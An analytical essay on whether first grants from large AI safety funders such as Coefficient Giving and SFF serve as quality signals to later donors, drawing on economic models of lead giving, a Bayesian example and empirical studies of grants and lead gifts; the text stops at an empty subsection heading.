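# First Grants from Major Funders as Signals for Later AI Safety Funding

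## Who funds new AI safety organizations

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some of this work happens in AI companies, universities and government institutes, but much of it happens in small nonprofits that depend on donations, most of which come from a handful of institutional funders. Other donors often take an organization's first grant (the first substantial one it receives from an institutional funder) as a sign that the organization is good. They may also draw conclusions when a funder declines to support an organization. How much these signs are worth depends partly on who the funders are, how much each gives, whose money it is, and how many people evaluate the organizations.

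### What a new organization needs, and why it is hard to judge

A new AI safety nonprofit mostly spends its money on people. Research groups also need computing power, and the cost can grow fast. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, Benjamin Todd (2025) gave the example of METR, which tests what AI models can do and whose compute budget was growing very rapidly. Training programs need stipends for their fellows. Some groups also need an established charity to receive money for them. For example, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the money for a research network called AFFINE goes to a separate charity, Ashgro.

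Funding for new AI safety organizations ranges from thousands of dollars to millions. On the online funding platform Manifund (2025), experts with their own budgets give early projects $5,000 to $50,000. Timaeus, a technical research group, started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four such experts, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders, in September 2026. Its smallest funding tier is $200,000 to $2 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

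A donor considering a new AI safety organization has little evidence to judge it by. The group has published little or nothing, and its founders may never have run anything before. It aims to lower the chance of a catastrophe years from now, and no statistic will show whether it has succeeded. Coefficient Giving (2025) conceded that formal cost-effectiveness estimates for each grant are less informative for goals of this sort (its example was bioterrorism), and that its staff rely instead on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and ranking grants against one another. Mistakes are also not corrected over time as they are in business, where a company that never makes a profit eventually closes.

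Few donors have the specialist knowledge to tell a good proposal on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) from a bad one. For global catastrophic risks, Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, generally favors pooled funds run by specialist grantmakers. Its *Effective Altruism Funds* explains that the field develops quickly and impact is hard to measure. Outsiders often can't find out whether a project still needs money, according to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a public database meant to fix this.

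### The funders

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which still supplies most of the money. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it works on, and its staff usually find grants through their own research. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding came to $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

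Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly designs giving strategies for very rich donors, though it also runs some funds of its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019 and for most of its life has had a single funder, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In each funding round, part-time "recommenders" read applications and propose amounts.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants to individuals and new projects. It began in 2017 and gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, spread over 100 to 200 annual grants, but recorded only 20 grants in 2025. Its managers stepped back in August 2026, and EA Funds, which housed it, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, whose grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000 (EA Funds, *Transformative AI Fund*).

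Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit, formerly called Polaris Ventures, that makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million and does not answer most of the proposals it receives. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded it in 2023, and it has made more than 150 grants with about one full-time staff member. Manifund, which also started in 2023, is the platform where projects post their proposals publicly.

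The table shows giving by these funders and a few others, as Manifund compiled it on November 1, 2026. The 2025 figures come mostly from grant lists and funders' statements. The 2026 figures are expectations that vary widely in quality, so the last column gives the basis for each.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Staff forecast |
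| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | The upper limit of its plans |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | A plan in a job advertisement |
| SFF | $35M | $64M | Recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Organizers' forecast for the first round |
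| AISTOF | about $15M (estimate) | $40M | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Extrapolation from ten months |
| LTFF, now Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Manifund's estimate |

Three of the funders are new, or nearly new, to AI safety giving. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and focuses on Europe and Asia. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, runs grant rounds modeled on SFF's. Two other funders, BlueDot Impact and the GTR AI Safety Fund, expect to give about $21 million between them.

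The table counts some of this money twice. Coefficient made a $25.6 million grant to BlueDot, which now makes grants itself; AISTOF gives partly through Manifund; and most of the LTFF's remaining money was to be distributed through Lightcone Commons. Not all of the money is for AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of SFF's 2025 total at about 86%, and the $409 million for Coefficient includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. The forecasts also change a lot. The July version of *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) projected about $350 million for Longview and about $20 million for Lightcone Commons. The table is useful for the order of the funders and their rough proportions, but probably not for much else.

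### Who recommends and who pays

Most of the organizations in the table distribute money from outside donors, and whoever evaluates a grant is often not the person funding it.

Coefficient Giving is the main case. Its staff investigate an organization and recommend a grant, and Good Ventures then decides whether to fund it. Coefficient's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". According to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), staff sometimes find outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to fund, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy, and other donors can still fund these. By then, Coefficient was also advising more than 20 other individuals who gave significant amounts to AI safety.

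At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), recommending grants is even more clearly separate from funding them. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists twelve recommenders but only one funder, Jaan Tallinn, with $34.92 million in expected grants. SFF warned that some recommendations might never become grants if Tallinn found them too difficult to complete. In October 2026, SFF publicly withdrew a recommendation because of the recipient's statements, and the funders did not pay the rest of the money.

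At the LTFF, by contrast, donors paid into a common pot and the fund's managers chose the grants. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the managers shut the fund when they left, instead of handing it to successors, because they believed donors had trusted them personally. Manifund gives each of its experts, called regrantors, a budget of $100,000 or more to grant at their own discretion. Longview mostly recommends grants to donors. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that Longview sends reports on its private funds directly to the donors and not to the public, partly so that those funds can support confidential projects.

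Grants from two different funders may come from the same donor. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder of SFF's main round in 2026 and is paying $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended, or 46%. He is also among the first funders of Lightcone Commons. In other cases, one group of evaluators directs money from many donors. Anyone who counts an organization's listed supporters can therefore overestimate how many people independently judged it worth funding.

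### How concentrated the money is

In January 2025 Todd estimated that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures, through Open Philanthropy. He had just served as a recommender for SFF, so he had seen many organizations' finances. Those that could get Good Ventures money often got 80% of their funding from it, which he called an extreme degree of centralization. Good Ventures had stopped funding some kinds of work and did not fully fund others, and he guessed that many organizations doing such work had access to only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money.

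Todd's estimate of "more than half" still looks right, based on a rough update using the figures in Manifund's bulletin. Across all rows, Coefficient accounts for about 72% of giving in 2025 and 54% of expected giving in 2026. The 72% doesn't mean that concentration rose after Todd wrote, since he counted one foundation's money and the bulletin leaves out many small donors. The fall to 54% is also uncertain, because much of it comes from the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, and that foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November 2026. Without that money, Coefficient's expected share is 62%. Including Moskovitz's contributions through SFF and Lightcone Commons would make the share linked to him slightly higher.

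In October 2025, while still named Open Philanthropy, Coefficient acknowledged that it and Good Ventures accounted for a large share of the field's philanthropy, and asked for other funders who could correct its blind spots. According to the July version of the bulletin, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been around for a long time. Money from a share offering by the AI company Anthropic, whose co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, may change that.

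New organizations also have trouble getting funders to notice them. Only six of the thirteen funders in the bulletin take general applications (SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund), and together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, under 8% of the total. Coefficient has open calls on particular subjects, but most of the remaining money goes to groups that a funder's staff found themselves or heard about from someone else. Todd thought Open Philanthropy could easily miss new organizations that needed less than $250,000 because it was large and short of staff.

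### How few people do the judging

About 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, according to a rough estimate from March 2026 that was made in about twenty minutes and with low confidence. Including program leaders, advisers and people in neighboring roles raises the estimate to perhaps 70 to 90. The staff column of Manifund's bulletin adds up to about 140, but that includes operations and communications staff. If there are still 30 to 60 evaluators, the giving expected for 2026 would be roughly $30–60 million per evaluator.

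People disagree about whether AI safety has too few grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) argues that it does. Luke Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog and leads a team at Coefficient, expected a new hire there to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, likewise warns that much of the new money might take years to deploy. However, Muehlhauser was recruiting at the time, and 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

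Commenters challenged Muehlhauser's post. Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and about 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, which didn't strike him as a heavy load. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that 1,400 was too low and that the comparison should count the people who *could* be working in the field if someone funded them. The writer Scott Alexander, who has been an SFF recommender, pointed out that SFF moves millions of dollars with the help of people it takes on for a month or two, and asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if that works. Muehlhauser replied that SFF responds to applications, whereas much of the work he was hiring for is spotting gaps and finding founders to fill them, which takes far more time.

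Counting the part-timers, the pool of judges is larger than 30 to 60 people. Besides its recommenders, SFF has around 40 people who can each approve quick grants from a budget of roughly $400,000–500,000. But even on a generous count, very few people have probably looked closely at any one new organization, and most of what they learned stays private.

A donor with $200,000 to give and a few free evenings can read a new group's website and perhaps talk to its founder. Coefficient's staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and seen the results, and Muehlhauser counts access to private information about grantees among their advantages. The donor can't reproduce any of that, but she can find out for free whether they funded the group. A prospective donor in roughly this position, writing in *GiveWell for AI Safety*, wanted to know why Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus and not the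 other organizations on a list, and added that the others might never have applied. The grant was public, but the funder's reasons were not. Someone short of time would understandably treat the grant as evidence, but it is unclear what it is evidence of without knowing the reasons for it.

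## Why an early grant can tell later donors something

Economists long found it hard to explain why charities announce early gifts, even though it seems natural to treat a respected funder's grant as evidence. The difficulty is free-riding. If a research group makes AI safer, everyone benefits, including people who gave nothing. A donor who cares only about how much work gets done, and not about the credit, has less reason to give once someone else has paid for some of it.

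In the set-up from *The informational value of sequential fundraising* (Vesterlund, 2002), a charity gains nothing by announcing the first gift if both donors already know it is good. Suppose donors A and B each have an income of $300,000, and each one's satisfaction is the square root of what she keeps plus the square root of the charity's total. If they give at the same time, each gives $100,000. If A instead gives first, in public, and can never give again, every extra dollar from her reduces B's gift by 50 cents, so she does best by giving nothing. The charity then gets only B's gift of $150,000 instead of $200,000. If A can't commit to giving only once, she gives again later and the total returns to $200,000. A laboratory experiment, *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009), also found lower totals when people gave in sequence.

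Fundraisers, however, believe that a leading donor attracts others. Vesterlund quotes the chairman of the trustees of Johns Hopkins University: "If I can get somebody to be the leader, others will follow."

An early grant can attract later donors without telling them anything about a project's quality. Some projects have fixed costs and are worthless below a certain size, so each donor may hold back for fear that the others will. *Seeds to Succeed*, by Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund, recounts James Andreoni's 1998 argument that a large announced gift can remove that fear. This probably matters for new AI safety groups, which need enough money for a whole salary before they can hire a researcher. An early grant can also pay for work that later funders can look at. The research group Timaeus started with $143,000 and later merged with an organization called Resolution, which Manifund reports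 led to a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest ever in AI safety. Because the first grant had paid for work that later funders could look at, the later grant doesn't show that they took the first one as evidence. A grant's *certification effect* is the part of its influence on later funding that comes from what others learn from the grant, rather than from what the money buys. The rest of the theory is about this effect.

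### A donor who pays to find out

In Vesterlund's model the charity is either good or useless, with equal probability, and only the charity knows which. It first decides whether to announce A's gift. A can then pay to find out which it is, and her investigation is never wrong. B sees the size of A's gift but not whether A investigated. B then gives, and A may add to her first gift.

If A finds that the charity is useless, she gives nothing, and B draws the right conclusion and gives nothing too. If A finds that it is good, giving $100,000, the amount she would give if everyone knew the charity was good, won't convince B. A could have skipped the investigation, saved its cost, and given $100,000 anyway to have B respond as if the charity were certainly good. B knows this, so A has to give more than she would be willing to give if she hadn't investigated.

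Such a gift exists because a bluffer thinks there is only an even chance that her money will do any good, whereas an informed A knows that it will. When useless charities announce gifts as readily as good ones, the threshold is 43% of A's income, or $129,000. B then gives $85,500, so the charity receives $214,500. This is more than the $200,000 it would receive if everyone knew its quality, because A gives $29,000 more to show that the charity is good and B gives only $14,500 less.

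All this depends on what it costs to investigate. If the cost is above 19% of A's income ($57,000 here), she doesn't investigate, and good and useless charities alike receive about $67,000. Below that, announcing the first gift can signal that a charity is good. Below 5% ($15,000), it is also possible that good charities keep the first gift secret. A investigates anyway, and B gives nothing because she expects A to support the charity if it deserves it. A good charity then gets less than $150,000. Vesterlund considers this outcome less plausible, since good charities do better by announcing.

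In Vesterlund's model, B can also pay for her own investigation, but she never does after A announces a gift. B then relies entirely on A's investigation for what she knows about the charity. This reliance is harmless in the model because A is never wrong.

### Why the leader has to give so much

*Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising* (Andreoni, 2006) allows a charity to be worthless, mediocre or excellent, which gives the leader a motive to deceive. She doesn't want to draw other people's money into a worthless charity, but if she finds a mediocre one, she would like others to think it excellent, because they would then give more to something she values.

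An invented example shows how a gift can still be credible. Suppose a leader would give a mediocre project $50,000 if she were being honest about its quality. If she could convince others that it was excellent, their extra giving would be worth $80,000 to her, so she would be willing to bluff with any gift below $130,000. If the project is excellent, the same extra giving does more good and is worth, say, $120,000 to her, so she would give up to $170,000 to convince them. Only a leader who has found an excellent project would give between $130,000 and $170,000, so followers can believe a gift of that size. As in Vesterlund's model, the excellent project raises more than it would if everyone knew its quality. But Andreoni notes that this bonus almost disappears when there are many donors.

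The model also allows a less informative outcome. If most projects worth funding are excellent, a leader may prefer to make an ordinary gift, from which followers learn only that the project isn't worthless. Andreoni rules this out by assuming that the leader can give again later and that followers can see whether she does. Without that assumption, a modest gift shows little more than that a project cleared a low bar. I suspect this is true of many small first grants.

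If donors have the same tastes, the richest donor leads, because giving up the money hurts her least. When she gives nothing, the others infer that she looked at the project and found it poor. This inference requires the richest donor to look at every project. Todd doubted that Coefficient does, so the lack of a Coefficient grant may tell AI safety donors less than many of them might think.

Some donors can investigate more easily than others. If no one knows who can do it most easily, donors wait, each hoping that someone else will go first. Andreoni suggests that a foundation or government can end the wait by running an impartial and selective grants process. Its budget is fixed and has competing uses, so it also gives something up when it makes a grant.

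Andreoni argues that if the leader offered to pay for everyone to inspect the project themselves, followers would refuse. As long as they stay uninformed, the leader has to make a large gift to show that the project is good, which saves them money. That seems a poor description of AI safety donors, some of whom have publicly asked for funders' reasons and would presumably read them.

The leader must also actually give the money. If she could announce a gift and then back out, followers would have no reason to believe her, which is why charities ask for legally binding pledges. A published SFF recommendation is weaker evidence in this respect than a completed grant.

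### Seed money or a matching offer

A leader can give an unconditional sum, called seed money, or promise to match what others give. Recent field experiments have found that seed money raises more, even though matching should make free-riding less tempting, because the charity also loses the leader's contribution when a follower holds back.

*Informative fundraising* (Krasteva and Saboury, 2021) explains this by what donors infer from a charity's choice between asking the lead donor for a matching gift and asking for seed money. If the lead donor already knows how good the charity is, later donors can learn it from the size of her gift, and every charity asks for a match. If she has to investigate to find out, she may not bother, and a good charity needs another way to stand out. It can ask for seed money, which exposes it to more free-riding. Mediocre charities do this less often, so later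 donors are right to expect higher quality when they see seed money.

Later donors can learn about a charity's quality from an early grant only if the lead donor sometimes checks that quality. Krasteva and Saboury show that when the lead donor never checks, good and bad charities raise the same amount, because nothing stops a bad one from copying a good one. They also expect newer charities to gain more from seed money than established ones, whose quality donors already know more about.

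That prediction seems to fit a new AI safety group. But followers learn something from seed money because the charity chose it when it could have asked for a match, and a group that has been turned away elsewhere and takes whatever it can get hasn't made that choice. The two kinds of gift can also differ little in practice, since a matching offer is effectively seed money if donors know that the funder will pay regardless. Andreoni reports that the Kresge Foundation, which usually required its grantees to raise matching funds, withdrew only 0.62% of the nearly $108 million it had pledged in 2000.

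### How much to update

In these models, the leader's investigation is always right. Real funders make mistakes, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a follower should change her mind when they might. Suppose that 20% of applicants are good, and that a lead funder (one whose decisions other donors watch and use as evidence) approves 60% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Of 100 applicants:

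| | Funded | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Bad | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 20 that get a grant, 12 are good, so a grant raises the chance that a group is good from 20% to 60%. Of the 80 that the funder declines, 8 are good, so a decline lowers the chance to 10%. As a formula:

P(good | grant) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

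P(good | decline) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%

Expressed as odds, the chance that a group is good is 1 to 4 before the decision. Good groups are six times as likely as bad ones to get a grant, so a grant multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 4. Good groups are a bit less than half as likely as bad ones to be declined (40% against 90%), so a decline cuts the odds to 1 to 9. With these numbers, a grant is stronger evidence than a decline because the funder is selective and declines many good groups along with the bad ones.

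A follower is a donor who decides after seeing what the lead funder did. A follower who supports only groups that are more likely good than not would fund none of these applicants on her own information. Once she saw which ones had a grant, she would fund all 20 of them, including eight bad ones.

The result depends on how often the funder approves bad groups. If it approved 30% of them instead of 10%, a grant would raise the chance that a group is good to only 33%, and our follower would no longer give. If it approved good and bad groups at the same rate, she would learn nothing from its grants, however large they were.

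This calculation doesn't include the size of the grant. In Vesterlund's and Andreoni's models, size matters because the leader might be bluffing, but here the follower knows how well the funder chooses. A small grant can therefore be good evidence even if it costs the funder little, provided that the funder is selective, isn't trying to impress anyone, and has a record from which the follower can estimate its error rates. Those rates are hard to estimate in AI safety because results are difficult to measure.

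### Does a small first grant qualify?

For a grant to work as a signal, the funder must have investigated properly, must want roughly what later donors want, and must have something to lose by choosing badly. Later donors must also be able to see its decision. A small first grant to an AI safety group meets some of these conditions better than others.

Coefficient Giving says that a typical grant investigation takes one to three months and around 20 hours of the applicant's time, far more than most donors could manage. But some senior staff have a small pool of money for "discretionary" grants that skip the standard approval process. A small grant to an unproven group could plausibly come from that pool, and a later donor who sees only the amount can't tell whether it did. Other funders have much less time for each decision. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has about one full-time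 employee, has averaged about a week per grant, including the time spent on applications it declined.

The people who investigate grants also vary. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, offers junior fellowships on Coefficient's technical team. Fellows co-lead grant investigations with a mentor, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. A grantmaker on that team wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that its headcount and its grants had both roughly tripled in a year, with about the same impact per dollar. If so, the team has stayed as selective as before, but it is assessing its own grants. The grantmaker also said that when the team isn't funding some kind of work, this is often because it lacks the capacity to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad.

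The post, which also appeared as *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, complicates the Bayes example as well. Its author spends most of their time soliciting better proposals, for example by pitching research agendas to promising researchers or steering applicants toward more ambitious plans. A grantmaker who helped shape a project knows it unusually well, but is also partly judging their own idea. It is hard to say whether such a grant deserves more or less weight than an ordinary one.

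Visibility is easier to assess. In Vesterlund's model, followers must know both the size of the gift and who gave it. Manifund publishes both, and several larger funders publish lists of grants, though some of Longview's giving is confidential. Declines are mostly private, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a group without a grant was declined or never applied. Suppose only half of all groups applied to the funder in the example, and the other half are just as good on average. A group without a grant then has about a 16% chance of being good, which is a little below the 20% the follower started with and well above the 10% she would assign if she mistook every missing grant for a decline. Groups can also miss out for reasons unrelated to their quality or their own choices. For example, lukeprog mentions that Coefficient closed one of its calls for proposals to free up staff for other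 work.

Most AI safety funders share the goal of preventing catastrophe, but they disagree about what helps. A donor who thinks interpretability research is useless won't give to an interpretability group even if a grant convinces her that the group is good at it. Outside AI safety, Karlan and List found that the Gates name had a much larger effect on people with a record of giving to poverty charities, as one would expect if shared goals matter. But shared goals don't remove every problem. In Andreoni's model, the leader would like others to overrate the project because she cares about it.

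Small grants most obviously fail the condition that the funder has money at stake. Coefficient's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, and a grant the size of Timaeus's first $143,000 would have been less than 0.1% of that, too little to be a sacrifice. For a Manifund regrantor with $100,000 to give, the average contribution to Timaeus of about $36,000 would be over a third of the budget, so the smaller funder's grant is in this sense the stronger signal. The regrantor is still giving away other people's money, but can't then spend it on anything else.

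Later donors also can't infer much from the exact amount. Andreoni's model requires an exceptionally large gift, which a new group with two employees has no use for. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance gives a typical range of $200,000 to $2 million a year. Where a grant falls in that range probably depends more on the group's payroll than on how impressed the funder was.

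Staff time may be a better measure of what a large funder gives up to make a small grant. If each evaluator in the field is responsible for $30–60 million a year, a week of one evaluator's time corresponds to roughly $600,000 to $1.2 million in grants. A funder that spends several weeks on a $200,000 request is giving up evaluator time worth more than the grant itself. Later donors would learn a good deal from knowing how long the evaluation took, but funders rarely publish the hours.

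Funders also have reputations to protect. The donors Coefficient advises, some with billions to give, would presumably listen less if it kept recommending ineffective organizations. But donors could take years to find out that an organization was ineffective, and by then few people may remember who made the first grant.

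## What studies of grants and lead gifts have measured

Theory can explain why a first grant might persuade later donors, but not how often it does. Suppose a group wins a first grant and later raises more than a similar group that was turned down. The grant may have had a certification effect on other funders, or it may have paid for work that impressed them. The group that was turned down may also have stopped applying for money, in which case the winner could raise more even if no funder had changed its mind.

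Data on which groups later raised money can't show whether funders approved earlier grant winners at a higher rate or the winners just applied more often. In an invented example, 100 groups narrowly win a grant and 100 narrowly miss it, and over the next few years 40 of the winners and 25 of the losers raise money elsewhere. If 80 groups on each side applied for that money, later funders approved half of the winners who applied and fewer than a third of the losers, either because they took the first grant as evidence or because the winners had more to show. If 80 winners and only 50 losers applied, the funders approved half of the applicants on each side, and the first grant need not have influenced them at all.

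### Telling donors about a gift

The most direct test of certification is to change what donors know about an early gift while keeping the money the same. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2001), in *Why Announce Leadership Contributions?*, did this in a laboratory with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. The students played 18 rounds in changing, anonymous pairs. In each round, a student could keep 40 pence or give it up so that both members of the pair received the same amount, which was equally likely to be nothing, 30 pence or 60 pence.

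In one version, only the first student knew the amount. A second student who knows nothing should keep her 40 pence, because giving brings her 30 on average. But if she sees her partner give, she can probably rule out the worthless case, which raises the average to 45 pence, so she should give too. If the first student expects to be copied, she should give even when the amount is 30 pence. Giving alone would cost her 10 pence, but if both give, each ends up with 60 pence instead of 40.

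The students mostly behaved this way, even in the first round. Followers gave 81% of the time after seeing their partner give and 8% after seeing her keep the money. When the amount was 30 pence, students who went first gave 75% of the time if their partner could see their choice and 15% if she couldn't. Announcing the first gift raised total giving by more than half.

People might also copy a gift out of fairness, so Potters and colleagues ran the game again with both students knowing the amount. Announcing the first gift then made no significant difference to the total. Fairness played some part, since a third of followers returned a partner's gift in the 30-pence case, but it can't explain most of the copying in the original game.

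When the amount was 60 pence, so that giving was plainly worthwhile, 97% of the followers who knew this gave, compared with 76% of those who had to rely on their partner's example. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005) ran a follow-up with 144 students, *After you*, in which some pairs voted on whether to reveal the first gift. Both had to agree, and in most cases they did. Unlike real donors, these students knew for certain that the first giver was fully informed.

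Karlan and List (2014), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?*, ran a similar experiment with real donors. TechnoServe, a charity that helps people in poor countries build businesses, wrote to 61,483 households that had given to other charities but never to TechnoServe. Every letter promised that a donor would add $2 for each $1 given. Half of the letters named the Gates Foundation as the donor, and the other half left the donor unnamed.

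The letters with the Gates name brought in 41 cents each, against 29 cents for the others, a rise of about 42%. Only about 1% of households gave anything, so the difference was between 338 gifts and 266, worth roughly $3,750. In a second experiment, 52,988 past donors received a letter that either offered a Gates match or didn't mention one, and the offer raised the average from 15 cents to 28. That comparison can't separate the effect of the name from that of the match, but it makes it less likely that the first result arose only because an anonymous match discourages giving.

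The terms of the match were identical, so the extra money in the main experiment came from the name. It is less clear that donors took the name as evidence of quality. Some may have wanted to join in with famous people, though Karlan and List thought this unlikely because the name had a clear effect only on past donors to poverty charities, who were probably more familiar with the foundation's work. The difference also outlasted the match, with 88 later gifts against 61, but people who have given once may give again out of habit, whatever their first reason. Karlan and List are more cautious in the abstract of the final version, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2020. They call the results consistent with a signal of quality and add that they have not ruled out other mechanisms.

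### Government grants to charities

Outside experiments, donors usually learn about a grant at about the time the charity gets the money. In *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, Heutel (2012) studied tax returns from almost 30,000 American social-service charities between 1998 and 2003. A government grant might reduce private gifts because donors think the charity needs less help, or increase them because donors think the government has checked the charity.

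Simply comparing grants with private donations wouldn't show which effect is larger, because a rise in demand for a charity's services could increase both. Heutel therefore predicted each charity's grants from how much its state's residents received in Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are old or disabled. This method assumes that generous states also give more to charities and that their generosity doesn't directly affect private donors. The estimates are wrong if either assumption is false.

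Heutel found that an extra dollar of grants brought in about 10 to 30 cents of private donations, although the effect was not statistically significant in most versions of the analysis. The effect was larger for young charities, shrinking by 1 to 2 cents for each year of a charity's age, and in the simpler versions it turned negative at around 40 years. This could be because donors know less about young charities and so learn more from a grant, or because young charities get more out of the money. The pattern disappeared when Heutel used the logarithm of age instead of age itself.

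The timing is slightly more helpful, because most of the extra donations came in the same year as the grant, which seems early for donors to be responding to finished work. However, the main analysis included only charities that filed returns in all six years, which excluded any founded during that period. Its results may not apply to an organization that has just received its first grant.

### Near-winners and near-losers

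Funders try to choose the applicants most likely to succeed, so winners would probably do better than losers even if the grants didn't help them. This was a problem for early studies of the US Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR), through which federal agencies fund research in small companies. Josh Lerner's 1999 study compared companies that won awards between 1983 and 1985 with a matched sample of similar companies. According to a summary in slides published by the National Academies, the winners grew more, but only if they had no earlier awards and were in regions with a lot of venture capital.

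Many economists took Lerner's result as a sign of certification, though the winners may already have been stronger in ways the matching missed. Researchers can match companies only on what they can observe, and the program's reviewers had read the proposals. The same slides describe a 2000 study by Scott Wallsten that compared 367 winners with 90 losers. He found no measurable effect on employment and concluded that the awards displaced private research spending.

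Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, found a better comparison in the Department of Energy's part of the program. Department officials rank the companies in each competition, about ten on average, without knowing how many will be funded. A separate office decides that number, usually one or two, so whether the second-ranked company gets an award depends largely on the budget. When two companies are funded, and the second- and third-ranked companies were about equally good beforehand, any later gap between those two should come from the award.

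Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Howell checked that companies on either side of the line had looked alike before the decision. She found that a $150,000 award raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, with more than half of this effect appearing within a year. The estimate applies to companies near the line. A company that the officials ranked far above the others might have found investors anyway.

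This method removes differences in earlier quality, but it can't show why winning helps. The near-winner has money and an award to show investors, while the near-loser has neither and may also be discouraged. The rise from 10% to 19% combines the effects of all these differences. Certification could easily be part of it, because investors see who won but not the ranking, so they might treat a company that barely won like an average winner.

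#### Did investors care about the award?

Howell used the rankings to test whether the officials could recognize good companies. If they could, the companies they ranked higher should have done better later, even among the winners. But apart from the jump at the line between winners and losers, a company's rank had no detectable relation to whether it raised venture capital, so an investor who knew this would learn nothing from an award.

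That last condition matters because investors may not have known it. Donors who can't measure a funder's error rates might follow that funder even if its choices are no better than chance. Howell acknowledged that her test assumes rational investors, but she interviewed about 30 of them, and nearly all dismissed the awards as evidence. One, Matthew Nordan of the venture firm Venrock, said that they "have no signal value" and mattered only if they gave a company time to test its idea. A few saw a small positive signal. The interviews are weaker evidence than the rankings because people don't always know what has influenced them.

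Howell also studied a larger second award. First-round winners could apply for a further $1 million, and passing a second round of selection should have reassured investors even more, but she found no consistent effect on venture capital. The companies that applied were not typical, however, and investors had already found many of the best companies by then. The 37% of first-round winners that didn't apply were about twice as likely as the others to raise venture capital within two years.

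Howell concluded that the first award helped mainly by paying for early tests. Winners produced about 2.7 times as many patents as losers over three years, and the effect was concentrated in young companies. Oscilla Power, which makes wave-power equipment, won an award in May 2011 to test its design and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive credited the test results and didn't think the award itself had persuaded anyone. The published paper, *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), however, says only that certification "likely does not explain the grant effect".

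She didn't directly measure whether losing companies gave up looking for investors. The 2014 draft found no robust effect of the awards on survival, but NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, her later overview of this research, lists survival among the outcomes that improved. Some of the gap in venture capital could therefore exist because losing companies closed.

First awards seem to matter most. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs*, found that an award's effect on patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, fell by 20% with each award the company had already won. This could be because investors know least about a company that has never won an award, or because such a company is likely to be short of money.

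#### A certificate without the money

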